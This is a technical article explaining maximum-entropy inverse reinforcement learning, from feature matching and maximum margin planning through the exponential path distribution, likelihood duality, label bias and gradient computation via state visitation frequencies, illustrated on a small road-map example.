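# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

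## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses records of how someone behaves to infer a reward function that would make such behaviour probable. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent aims for a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the maximum-entropy method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes that taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose.

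*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to explain why a learner might infer a reward instead of copying recorded actions. A driver weighs following distance against speed, lane, distance from the kerb and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write those weights down, even though they knew how to drive. Repeating a recorded drive move for move would not help either, because the traffic differs every time. A learner that has a reward can solve for new behaviour in traffic that nobody recorded.

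### States, policies and paths

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ after action a, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s), and either a fixed horizon or a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A path ζ is the full sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy.

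Suppose a small road map has four places: a start S, a goal G, and two places between them, X and Y. A driver can go from S to X or Y. The only road from X leads to G, while roads from Y lead to both G and X. Each action has a certain outcome and a trip ends at G, so the example needs no discounting. The data are ten recorded trips by one driver. The literature calls the driver the expert and each recorded trip a demonstration.

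To keep the unknown reward manageable, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart and colleagues after them, assumed that it is linear in known features of the state:

R(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state s, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. In the road map the two features are "this is X" and "this is Y", so f(X) = (1, 0), f(Y) = (0, 1), and both S and G have (0, 0). θ_X and θ_Y are then the rewards for one visit to X and one visit to Y. Summing the features along a path ζ gives its feature counts, f(ζ), and the total reward of the path is θ · f(ζ).

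| Route | Trips out of ten | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-X-G | 6 | 1 | 0 | θ_X |
| S-Y-G | 3 | 0 | 1 | θ_Y |
| S-Y-X-G | 1 | 1 | 1 | θ_X + θ_Y |

The expert's average feature counts over the ten trips are 0.7 for X and 0.4 for Y, which we write as μ_E = (0.7, 0.4).

A policy has averages of the same kind. Its expected visitation frequency D(s) is the mean number of visits to s on a path that the policy produces, and its expected feature counts follow from that:

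μ(π) = Σ_s D(s) f(s)

Suppose a policy turns towards X at S with probability 0.6, and at Y drives on to G with probability 0.75. It has D(X) = 0.7 and D(Y) = 0.4, the same values as the driver. They add up to 1.1 because one trip in ten passes through both places. Each value is a mean number of visits, so on a map with loops it could exceed 1.

### A problem with too many answers

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the expert's paths and the MDP without its reward. It knows the roads and where each turn leads, and has to find θ. Ng and Russell were the first to study this problem systematically for MDPs, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began with the easier case in which the expert's whole policy is known and optimal, and described every reward consistent with it.

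Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition in a few lines. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from s onwards under the expert's policy, and let a* be the action that the expert takes in s. Because R(s) depends on the state alone, the agent collects it whichever action follows, and it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

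If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so it holds whatever the expert did. Every behaviour, including the expert's, is therefore optimal under the all-zero reward.

Many less trivial rewards also pass. Suppose all ten trips had gone S-X-G. That route is the best one whenever θ_X ≥ θ_Y and θ_X ≥ θ_X + θ_Y, which simplifies to θ_Y ≤ 0 and θ_Y ≤ θ_X. The weights (0, −1), (5, −2) and (−1, −3) all meet these conditions. The first driver is indifferent to X, the second likes it a lot and the third would rather avoid it, but all three drive the same way, so recording more trips would not distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward stays unidentified even under perfect information about optimal behaviour.

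Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they addressed it with a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This turns the search into a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two additions that the programme needs. The reward must have an upper bound, because doubling a reward doubles every gap between policies, and a penalty on the reward's absolute size favours rewards that are zero in most states. The method gives a definite answer, but nothing in it implies that the expert's own reward is the one with the widest gap.

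### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and asked for less: a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's reward, whatever that reward may be. For a linear reward this is possible without knowing θ, and the proof takes two lines. The expected total reward of a policy is

E[Σ_t θ · f(s_t)] = θ · E[Σ_t f(s_t)] = θ · μ(π),

so if μ(π) = μ_E, then θ · μ(π) = θ · μ_E for every θ.

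The proof takes one step, which is to move the constant weights outside the expectation. In the road map, any policy with counts (0.7, 0.4) earns 0.7 θ_X + 0.4 θ_Y on average, the same as the driver, whatever the two weights are. Conversely, if two policies earn the same on average under every θ, they earn the same under a θ that rewards only one feature, so their counts are equal for each feature. If the counts differ by a vector of length ε and θ has length at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

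The guarantee of equal return depends on both the expert and the features. If the expert drives badly, a policy that matches the expert will also drive badly. If the true reward has a part that the features leave out, the policy can do worse than the expert. Abbeel and Ng give a bound on this shortfall that is proportional to the largest value of the missing part.

To find a matching policy, they alternated between guessing weights and solving for the best policy under them. Each guess is the θ of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. They added the best policy for that θ to the set and repeated the process until no weights gave the expert a noticeable lead. On the road map, start with the policy that always drives S-X-G and has counts (1, 0). The expert's counts differ from these by (−0.3, 0.4), so the widest margin comes from θ = (−0.6,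 0.8), and the best route under those weights is S-Y-G, with counts (0, 1). Against both policies, the widest margin is only 0.07, with θ at about (0.71, 0.71), and the best route under those weights is S-Y-X-G, with counts (1, 1). The expert's counts now lie inside the triangle of the three count vectors, so no weights put the expert ahead of all three policies, and the loop stops. Drawing one of the policies at random before each trip, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, reproduces the expert's counts of (0.7, 0.4).

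The weights began with a penalty on X, although the driver passed X on seven trips out of ten, and ended with equal bonuses for X and Y. Neither pair of weights is an estimate of what the driver wants. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their guarantee rests on the matched counts and that the algorithm need not recover the underlying reward.

In their experiments on grids of 128 by 128 cells, where they had set the true reward themselves, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer recorded paths than directly copying actions required. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. For the style that avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, the demonstrator spent 59.8 per cent of the time in that lane and the learned policy 60.4 per cent. For another style, the demonstrator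 kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned weights included a small positive reward for collisions. The driving results are weaker evidence than the grid results because there was no true reward to score them against and the researchers picked each final policy by inspection.

More than one policy can match the same counts, in which case the learner needs a way to choose among them. On the current map only one policy matches, because the three route probabilities must add up to 1 and give 0.7 visits to X and 0.4 to Y, and only 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do so. If the map also had a direct road from S to G, which the driver never took, the recorded mixture would still match, but so would a policy that drives S-X-G on 30 per cent of trips, S-Y-X-G on 40 per cent and the direct road on 30 per cent. A continuous range of policies between these two would also match. Removing a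 feature has the same effect. If the learner counts only visits to X, nothing determines how to split the 70 per cent of trips through X between S-X-G and S-Y-X-G.

All of these policies earn the same expected reward under every linear reward function, so the choice among them may not matter to someone who only wants a competent driver. It matters for predicting the next trip, however, because some of the policies never use the direct road. Ziebart and colleagues' main complaint about feature matching was that imperfect behaviour calls for a mixture of policies, many mixtures fit, and Abbeel and Ng had offered no principle for choosing among them.

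### Maximum margin planning and the imperfect expert

Between the two papers came another attempt to settle the ambiguity. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on outdoor robots that plan a route over a map of costs, which engineers had until then tuned by hand. They looked for weights under which the expert's path beats every other path, and beats it by more the worse the other path is. A loss function L measures how bad an alternative is; a simple choice is the number of places on it that the expert did not visit. For each demonstration ζ_E and every alternative ζ, the weights should satisfy

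θ · f(ζ_E) + slack ≥ θ · f(ζ) + L(ζ).

The slack is a non-negative allowance for demonstrations that cannot meet the requirement. Training minimises the total penalty on slack plus a penalty on the size of θ. The all-zero reward no longer escapes penalty, because with θ = 0 the inequality becomes slack ≥ L(ζ), which requires positive slack wherever an alternative has a positive loss. The penalty on size then selects one θ from those that remain.

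The method did well on the task it was designed for. From one example path over a satellite image, the planner learned to follow roads on a part of the image it had not seen. With a different example path, it learned to choose routes hidden among trees. A classifier that predicted only the next move was right about 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor routes, presumably because small errors add up over a long path.

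Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, and that this is common because people make mistakes and the model of the environment omits things they respond to. The ten trips are such a case, since the driver did not always take the same route. For all three routes to be optimal, they must have equal rewards, so θ_X = θ_Y = θ_X + θ_Y, and the only solution is zero for both. This zero reward explains nothing about the driver's choices, whereas too many rewards explained them when the driver always took the same route.

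Slack keeps the optimisation solvable, but the resulting planner may not match the driver's counts. With the loss counted as above, a penalty proportional to slack and a light penalty on θ, the best weights are θ_X = 0 and θ_Y = −1. The six S-X-G trips then need no slack. The other four trips enter the result only as violations. Each S-Y-G trip needs 2 units of slack and the S-Y-X-G trip needs 1, for a total of 7, compared with 9 for the all-zero weights. S-X-G is the single best route under these weights, so the planner sends every car that way, giving counts of (1, 0) instead of the driver's (0.7, 0.4).

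Ratliff and colleagues would not necessarily count this as a failure. They wanted a planner that imitates good routes on new maps, and they took no position on whether the expert was maximising any reward. They also objected that feature matching assumes the learner can match the expert's counts, which is demanding because a policy that does so performs near the expert's level under every linear reward simultaneously. Their choice is reasonable for a robot that needs one good route, but it is the wrong kind of model for a driver who takes the second-best road three times in ten, because a planner that returns the best path assigns no probability to the others. Ziebart and colleagues kept the requirement of matched counts and, among the distributions over paths that satisfy it, chose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path beyond what the counts require.

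## The maximum-entropy probability of a path

The entropy of a distribution P over paths is

H(P) = −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ),

with natural logarithms here and below. It is zero when one path is certain, and it reaches its largest value, log N, when N paths are equally probable. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for assigning probabilities on partial knowledge: among all the distributions that agree with the known facts, take the one with the greatest entropy. He described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and he showed that the standard calculations of statistical mechanics follow from it. Ziebart and colleagues first applied the rule to paths in an extended abstract in 2007 and developed it in the 2008 paper. Their known facts are the expert's average feature counts.

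On the road map with the extra direct road from S to G, a range of distributions matches the driver's counts, and the maximum-entropy rule selects one of them. If S-Y-X-G has probability t, the other routes have probabilities 0.7 − t (S-X-G), 0.4 − t (S-Y-G) and t − 0.1 (the direct road). The table shows the two ends of the range and the distribution with the greatest entropy, at t = 0.28.

| Distribution | S-X-G | S-Y-G | S-Y-X-G | S-G | Entropy |
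|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's recorded shares (t = 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Maximum entropy (t = 0.28) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| Other end of the range (t = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

In the maximum-entropy distribution, visits to X and visits to Y are independent, since the probability of passing both is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The two averages do not show whether a driver who passes Y is more or less likely to pass X as well, so the distribution assumes no correlation. It also assigns a probability of 18 per cent to the direct road, which the driver never took. The learner uses only the feature counts of the recorded trips, and the direct road is represented only by zero counts for X and Y. To learn that the driver avoids this road, the learner needs a feature for it.

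### A defence by worst-case loss

Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed why ignorance should favour the most even distribution. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a defence that does not appeal to ignorance. A forecaster announces a probability q(ζ) for every route ζ. If the driver then takes route ζ, the forecaster's loss is −log q(ζ), the log loss, which is small if the announced probability was high and infinite if it was zero. An opponent chooses the true distribution of routes from those with the known feature counts. The announcement with the lowest worst-case expected loss is the maximum-entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid trace this result to work by Topsøe in 1979.

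The proof uses the form of the maximum-entropy distribution derived below, p*(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z. A forecaster who announces p* has a log loss of log Z − θ · f(ζ) on route ζ. This loss is linear in the feature counts, so the expected loss is log Z − θ · μ_E under every distribution that the opponent may choose. On the road map it is 1.28, the entropy of p*. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, the opponent can choose p* as the true distribution. Expected log loss is lowest when the announcement equals the truth, so the forecaster's expected loss is then greater than 1.28.

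The forecaster could instead announce the driver's recorded shares. The expected loss would then be only 0.90 if those shares are the true probabilities, but infinite if the driver has any chance of using the direct road. Announcing a probability of one quarter for each route avoids an infinite loss, but the loss is higher than necessary, at log 4 = 1.39 whichever route the driver takes.

Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend the principle on the strength of this argument. They point out that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, which their result does not resolve. The argument also depends on the loss. They define other entropies for other losses, so it does not directly support Shannon's entropy for a robot that must name one route and scores only if that route is right. The argument is a good reason to use p* as a cautious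 forecast when the counts are all one knows, but it is not evidence that drivers choose their routes this way.

### Deriving the exponential form

Ziebart and colleagues stated the resulting distribution for deterministic environments, where each action has one certain outcome, without working through the algebra. The problem is to choose a probability for every possible path so as to

maximise −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

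subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μ_E and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. Feature matching is one constraint per feature, so it needs a list of multipliers, θ. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 needs a single multiplier, η:

L(P, θ, η) = −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) − μ_E) + η (Σ_ζ P(ζ) − 1).

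At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to the probability of each path is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + η = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(θ · f(ζ)) times exp(η − 1), a factor that is the same for every path. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes that factor, and so

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ · f(ζ)).

Z is called the partition function, a name from statistical mechanics. Its sum runs over every path the environment allows, including paths the expert never took. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the only maximum.

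The entropy problem is defined using only paths, features and feature averages, without a reward. Its multipliers θ appear in the solution as θ · f(ζ), which is the total reward of a path if θ are the reward weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explicitly says that the reward is linear in the features because the learner chose to match the averages of those features. The 2007 abstract has exp(−w · f) instead of exp(θ · f) because its weights are costs.

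On the map with the direct road, the weights that match the driver's counts are θ_X = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and θ_Y = log(2/3) ≈ −0.41. On the original map, with three routes, they are θ_X = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10 and θ_Y = log(1/6) ≈ −1.79. The ten trips are the same in both cases, but the weight on X changes sign. With a direct road available, a driver who passes X on seven trips out of ten seems to like X. Without one, every driver has to pass X or Y, so the main thing left to explain is why so few trips pass both, and negative weights on both places account for that. Anyone applying the method therefore has to choose carefully which paths count as possible.

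The distribution that maximizes entropy is unique, but more than one list of weights can produce it. If the learner added a feature for arrival at G, its value would be 1 for every route, so any weight on it would multiply every exponential and Z by the same factor, leaving the probabilities unchanged. There may also be no finite weights that match the observed counts. If all ten trips had gone S-X-G, matching the counts of (1, 0) would require a probability of exactly 1 for that route. An exponential is never zero, so the other two routes always keep some probability, and the fit keeps improving as θ_Y falls towards minus infinity.

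Loops in the road network make the number of possible paths infinite, so the partition function can diverge. Suppose two streets each lead around a block and back to the same corner, with a reward of −0.5 per lap. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, and together they contribute (2e^−0.5)ⁿ ≈ 1.21ⁿ to the partition function, so the sum diverges even though every lap has a negative reward. With a reward of −1 per lap, the terms shrink and the sum is finite. Ziebart and colleagues noted this problem for trips that end at a goal without a time limit. They argued that the entropy-maximising weights must make the sum converge when every demonstration reaches the goal in a finite number of steps. They added that the sum always converges with a fixed horizon or discounted rewards.

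### The same weights maximise the likelihood

A statistician could reach the same weights without mentioning entropy. Assume that the expert draws paths with probability exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), and look for the θ under which the recorded trips are most probable. For m demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

(1/m) Σ_i log P(ζ_i | θ) = θ · μ_E − log Z(θ),

because the mean of the f(ζ_i) is μ_E. More recent work, such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), still starts from this objective.

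To see the connection, put the exponential form back into the Lagrangian. The entropy of that distribution is log Z(θ) − θ · Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ). The second term cancels against part of the feature-matching term, and what remains is

log Z(θ) − θ · μ_E,

which is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed. In a concave problem such as this one, the correct multipliers are those that minimise this remaining function, called the dual. Minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. At the solution its value also equals the greatest entropy: on the original road map, the entropy of the fitted distribution and the average negative log-likelihood of the ten trips are both 0.90.

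This duality helps in fitting θ. The log-likelihood is a linear function minus log Z, which is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave in θ and a search that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The duality also suggests how to handle sampling error. Ten trips give only rough averages, and matching them exactly treats chance variation as preference. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that if each feature's average only has to match within an error bound, the likelihood problem gains a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. The penalty is heavier for features with less certain averages.

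### What the formula implies about the expert

The partition function cancels when one compares two paths:

P(ζ₁) / P(ζ₂) = exp(θ · f(ζ₁) − θ · f(ζ₂)).

Paths with equal total reward are therefore equally probable, and one more unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. The driver takes S-X-G twice as often as S-Y-G, so its reward must be higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the difference between the fitted weights of −1.10 and −1.79.

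The scale of the rewards therefore affects the expert's predicted behaviour, which it would not if the expert always took the best path. Doubling all rewards does not change which route is best, but here it squares every ratio of probabilities. The driver's ratio of 6 : 3 : 1 would become 36 : 9 : 1, and the share of S-X-G would rise from 60 to 78 per cent. Scaling up the weights thus describes an expert who departs from the best path less often.

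The all-zero reward also no longer explains all behavior. It now predicts that every route is equally common, which on the original map means an average of about 0.67 visits per trip to each of X and Y. The driver's counts of 0.7 and 0.4 rule it out. This requires assuming that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses over the whole path.

### Choosing a route or choosing at each junction

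An older way to allow for imperfect choices applies the exponential to single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from s onwards if the agent takes action a and behaves optimally afterwards. The local model is

P(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q*(s, a′)).

Ramachandran and Amir, and Neu and Szepesvári, used an action-based model in 2007, in which the probability of each action depends on its value. On the original road map with all rewards at zero, every action has the same value, so the driver turns towards X or Y with probability 1/2 each, and at Y takes the road to G or X with probability 1/2 each. S-X-G therefore has probability 1/2, while S-Y-G and S-Y-X-G have probability 1/4 each. Under the path model, each of the three routes has probability 1/3, so the driver turns towards Y with probability 2/3.

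Ziebart and colleagues used an example of this shape to object to the local model. Its probabilities add up to 1 separately at each junction, so a route competes only with the alternatives there, not with routes that branched off earlier. All the probability that reaches X continues through its one exit, while the half that reaches Y is split between two. Routes with few side roads therefore gain probability at the expense of routes with many, an effect known as label bias from earlier work on models that assign labels to the items in a sequence. The local model's probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. On the way back from G to S along the same roads, X is the junction with two exits, so the route through X alone drops from 1/2 to 1/4 and the route through Y alone rises to 1/2. The path model gives each route 1/3 in both directions.

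The bias can make a worse route more probable than a better one. If θ_X = −0.1 and θ_Y = 0.1, S-Y-G is the best route, with reward 0.1, and S-X-G is the worst, with reward −0.1. The local model gives the worst route the highest probability, 45 per cent, and the best route only 29 per cent. The path model gives the best route 37 per cent and the worst 30 per cent.

Another objection is computational, because fitting the local model is not a convex problem and a search can stop at a poor answer. The maximum inside Q* causes this by putting a convex term where the path model's log-likelihood has a linear one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues raised this objection in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They added that the fitted local model is not guaranteed to earn the same reward as the expert, whereas matching feature counts does guarantee this.

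A defender of the local model can reply that people do not choose whole routes from a list. A driver at S judges where each of the two turns could lead and picks one, perhaps wrongly, then faces a new choice at the next junction. If such a driver is indifferent, the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 split is correct, and having two ways onward from Y is no reason to turn towards Y. The path model's predictions also depend on how the map is drawn. If the road from Y to G becomes two parallel lanes, three of the four paths now pass through Y, and the predicted share of turns towards Y at S rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although nothing the driver cares about has changed. The local model keeps that share at 1/2, but it too raises the probability of taking an exit from a junction when that exit is drawn as two.

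The ten trips cannot distinguish the two models, because both reproduce them exactly, the path model with weights of (−1.10, −1.79) and the local model with (−1.10, −1.50). The path model needs the larger penalty on Y to offset the extra probability that Y gains from having two exits. If the road from Y to X closed, however, the path model would predict S-X-G on 67 per cent of trips and the local model on 60 per cent. On the Pittsburgh taxi data the path model predicted unseen routes better, which is some evidence in its favour for drivers who know the city well. The case for step-by-step choice is much stronger when actions have uncertain outcomes, since nobody can then select a complete path in advance. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) rebuilt the method for that situation around the choice of each action.

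### Entropy over paths, not over rewards

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the entropy of a distribution over paths. It returns one list of weights, with no probabilities attached to other lists. Accounts of the method often attach the entropy to the wrong object. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) introduces entropy methods as a way to obtain a distribution over potential reward functions, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a maximum-entropy distribution over reward functions. In both works, however, the equations that follow maximise the entropy of a distribution over paths.

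Arora and Doshi's equation also mistakenly sums over the demonstrated paths instead of all possible paths. On the map with the direct road, implementing the equation literally would leave out the one route the driver never took, and the fit would give −1.10 for X instead of 0.85.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a different method that Ramachandran and Amir introduced with the local choice model, does use a distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and raises the probabilities of candidates that make the demonstrations likely. That distribution usually narrows as more trips are recorded. The entropy of the path model does not depend on the amount of data. Ten thousand trips with average counts of (0.7, 0.4) give the same weights and entropy as ten trips with the same averages, because the entropy measures how much the driver's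 routes vary, not how well the learner knows the reward.

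## Why the gradient is a difference of state visitation frequencies

On the road map with three routes, the fitted weights follow directly from the ratios between the numbers of trips the driver took on each route. This doesn't work on larger maps, so the learner starts from a guess for θ and improves it repeatedly using the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. A small increase in a weight makes the recorded trips more probable if its derivative is positive, and a small decrease does so if the derivative is negative.

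### Differentiating the log-likelihood

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ · μ_E − log Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ · f(ζ)).

The first term is linear, so its derivative with respect to θ_k is the expert's average count for feature k. The second term needs two rules of calculus, which *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) spells out: the derivative of log u is u′/u, and the derivative of exp(u) is u′ exp(u). Together they give

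∂ log Z / ∂θ_k = (1/Z) Σ_ζ f_k(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)),

where f_k(ζ) is the count of feature k on path ζ. Each exponential divided by Z is the probability of that path, so the right-hand side equals Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_k(ζ), the expected count of feature k under the model. For all features at once,

∇L(θ) = μ_E − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ).

With both weights at zero, the three routes of the road map are equally probable, and the calculation is short.

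| Route | Probability | Visits to X | Visits to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-X-G | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| S-Y-G | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| S-Y-X-G | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's expected count | | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Driver's average count | | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Gradient (driver minus model) | | +0.033 | −0.267 |

The learner should therefore raise the weight on X slightly and lower the weight on Y by more. When the gradient reaches zero, the model's expected counts equal the driver's, as feature matching requires.

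The demonstrations enter the gradient only through μ_E, so any sampling error in μ_E causes an equal error in the gradient. With ten trips, the standard error of the driver's average for X is about 0.14, roughly four times the gap of 0.033. One fewer trip through X would have made the gradient's X component negative. Ziebart and colleagues noted that, for features of bounded size, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

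*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learner that receives a small batch of demonstrations at each step and replaces μ_E with the batch's average counts. At zero weights, a batch of one S-X-G trip would give a gradient of (0.33, −0.67). At any fixed θ, the gradients from the ten individual trips average to the full gradient, because the expert's counts enter it linearly.

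Published versions of the formula differ in scale and sign. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sums the log-likelihoods of the demonstrations instead of averaging them, which would make the gradient for ten trips ten times as large and require a smaller step size. Software that minimises a loss needs the negative log-likelihood, whose gradient is the model's counts minus the expert's. Mixing up the two signs trains the model to avoid what the expert did.

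### From paths to states

The formula still contains a sum over every path. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh as over 300,000 road segments with 900,000 transitions between them, or about three ways out of each segment. With three choices at each step, a driver has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of twenty transitions from a single starting point.

Let n_s(ζ) be the number of times that path ζ visits state s. The feature counts of a path are sums over its states, so f(ζ) = Σ_s n_s(ζ) f(s). Substituting this into the expected counts and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

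Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ) = Σ_s [Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) n_s(ζ)] f(s) = Σ_s D(s) f(s).

The quantity in square brackets is the expected visitation frequency D(s). The gradient becomes

∇L(θ) = μ_E − Σ_s D(s) f(s).

For a given start and destination in Pittsburgh, the learner now needs about 300,000 numbers, however long the trips are. Dynamic programming reduces the computation by finding every D(s) without listing the paths. Exchanging the sums would not reduce it alone, because the definition of D(s) still sums over paths.

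The exchange works only for features that add up along a path. Suppose the learner wanted a feature that equals 1 when a route passes both X and Y. On the map with the direct road, the driver's recorded shares and the maximum-entropy distribution have the same D(X) and D(Y), but 10 per cent of trips pass both places under the first and 28 per cent under the second. The visitation frequencies cannot determine this feature's expected value. The learner can instead attach the feature to the road from Y to X, which a trip uses exactly when it passes both places. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gives the gradient for features of states, actions and transitions. For a transition feature, the expected number of times the agent makes each transition replaces D(s).

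If a visit after t steps contributes γᵗ to the expert's feature counts, it must also contribute γᵗ to D(s). Snoswell and colleagues include the discount factor in the expert's counts but omit it from the model's visits, in both their equations and their pseudocode. A program that implemented them as written with γ below 1 would compare discounted counts with undiscounted ones and learn the wrong weights.

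### One free reward for each state

The formula is easiest to read when every state has its own reward, with no features to tie states together. The feature list of a state then has a 1 in that state's position and zeros elsewhere. Write D_E(s) for the expert's mean number of visits to s. The derivative with respect to that state's reward is

∂L / ∂R(s) = D_E(s) − D(s).

The learner raises a state's reward if the expert visits it more often than the model predicts, and lowers the reward if the expert visits it less often. X and Y already have separate weights on the road map, so the gradient in the table is the difference between the expert's visit frequencies and the model's. Separate rewards for S and G would never change, because every route visits each exactly once and the difference is always zero.

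The derivative gives only the direction of the next small step, with all the other rewards at their current values, so a positive derivative does not mean that the final reward will be positive. At zero weights, the derivative for X is +0.033, but the fitted weight on X is −1.10.

If the expert never visited a state s, then D_E(s) = 0 and the derivative is −D(s), which is negative at every finite reward as long as some path reaches s. For example, if the direct road from S to G had its own weight, the derivative for that weight would start at −0.25, and the weight would keep falling without limit. Ten trips without the direct road are weak evidence for an infinitely negative reward, so a learner with one reward per state needs a penalty on rewards of large magnitude or some other way to keep them finite.

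Shared features are one such restraint, because the weights that determine an unvisited state's reward also affect states that the expert did visit. But they also mean that the model's visits no longer have to match the expert's in each state. Suppose X and Y share one weight, so that the only feature count is the total number of visits to either place. The driver averages 1.1 visits, with 0.7 to X and 0.4 to Y. The fitted model matches this total with route probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which give 0.55 visits to each place. The model has 0.15 too few visits to X and 0.15 too many to Y, and these errors cancel in the gradient.

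### Rewards that are not linear in the weights

Suppose R(s) is any differentiable function of the parameters θ. A parameter affects the likelihood only through the rewards of the states, so the chain rule gives

∂L / ∂θ_k = Σ_s (D_E(s) − D(s)) ∂R(s) / ∂θ_k.

The first factor is the derivative with respect to the reward at s, treated as a free variable, and the second is the derivative of that reward with respect to the parameter. For a linear reward, the second factor is f_k(s), and the formula reduces to the earlier one. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bases the reward on a distance between a state's features and the parameters. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, uses the same two-part calculation to train neural networks as reward functions, with the difference in visits at each state as the error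 signal.

The formula holds for such rewards, but a zero gradient no longer guarantees matched counts. For example, if the reward of X is fixed at zero and the reward of Y is −w², with w as the only parameter, the derivative with respect to w is (0.4 − D(Y)) × (−2w). This is zero at w = 0, although the model's expected number of visits to Y is 0.667 per trip and the driver's average is only 0.4. A gradient search that starts at w = 0 never moves, even though that point is a local minimum of the likelihood, between two equal maxima at w ≈ ±1.05.

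Gleave and Toyer (2022) acknowledge in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the justification from feature matching and maximum entropy no longer holds when the reward is non-linear, though they add that the method still seems to work well in practice. That leaves the likelihood argument, which depends on the expert choosing paths with probability proportional to exp(reward).

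### Why each new reward needs a new policy

D(s) depends on the current reward, so it is out of date as soon as the learner changes a weight. Adding the whole gradient from the table to the starting weights gives θ = (0.033, −0.267). The model's expected visits are now 0.704 to X and 0.601 to Y, and the new gradient is (−0.004, −0.201). The derivative for X has changed sign because lowering the reward of Y sent more trips through X alone, and the model now visits X slightly too often. The weight on X falls from here on and ends up negative.

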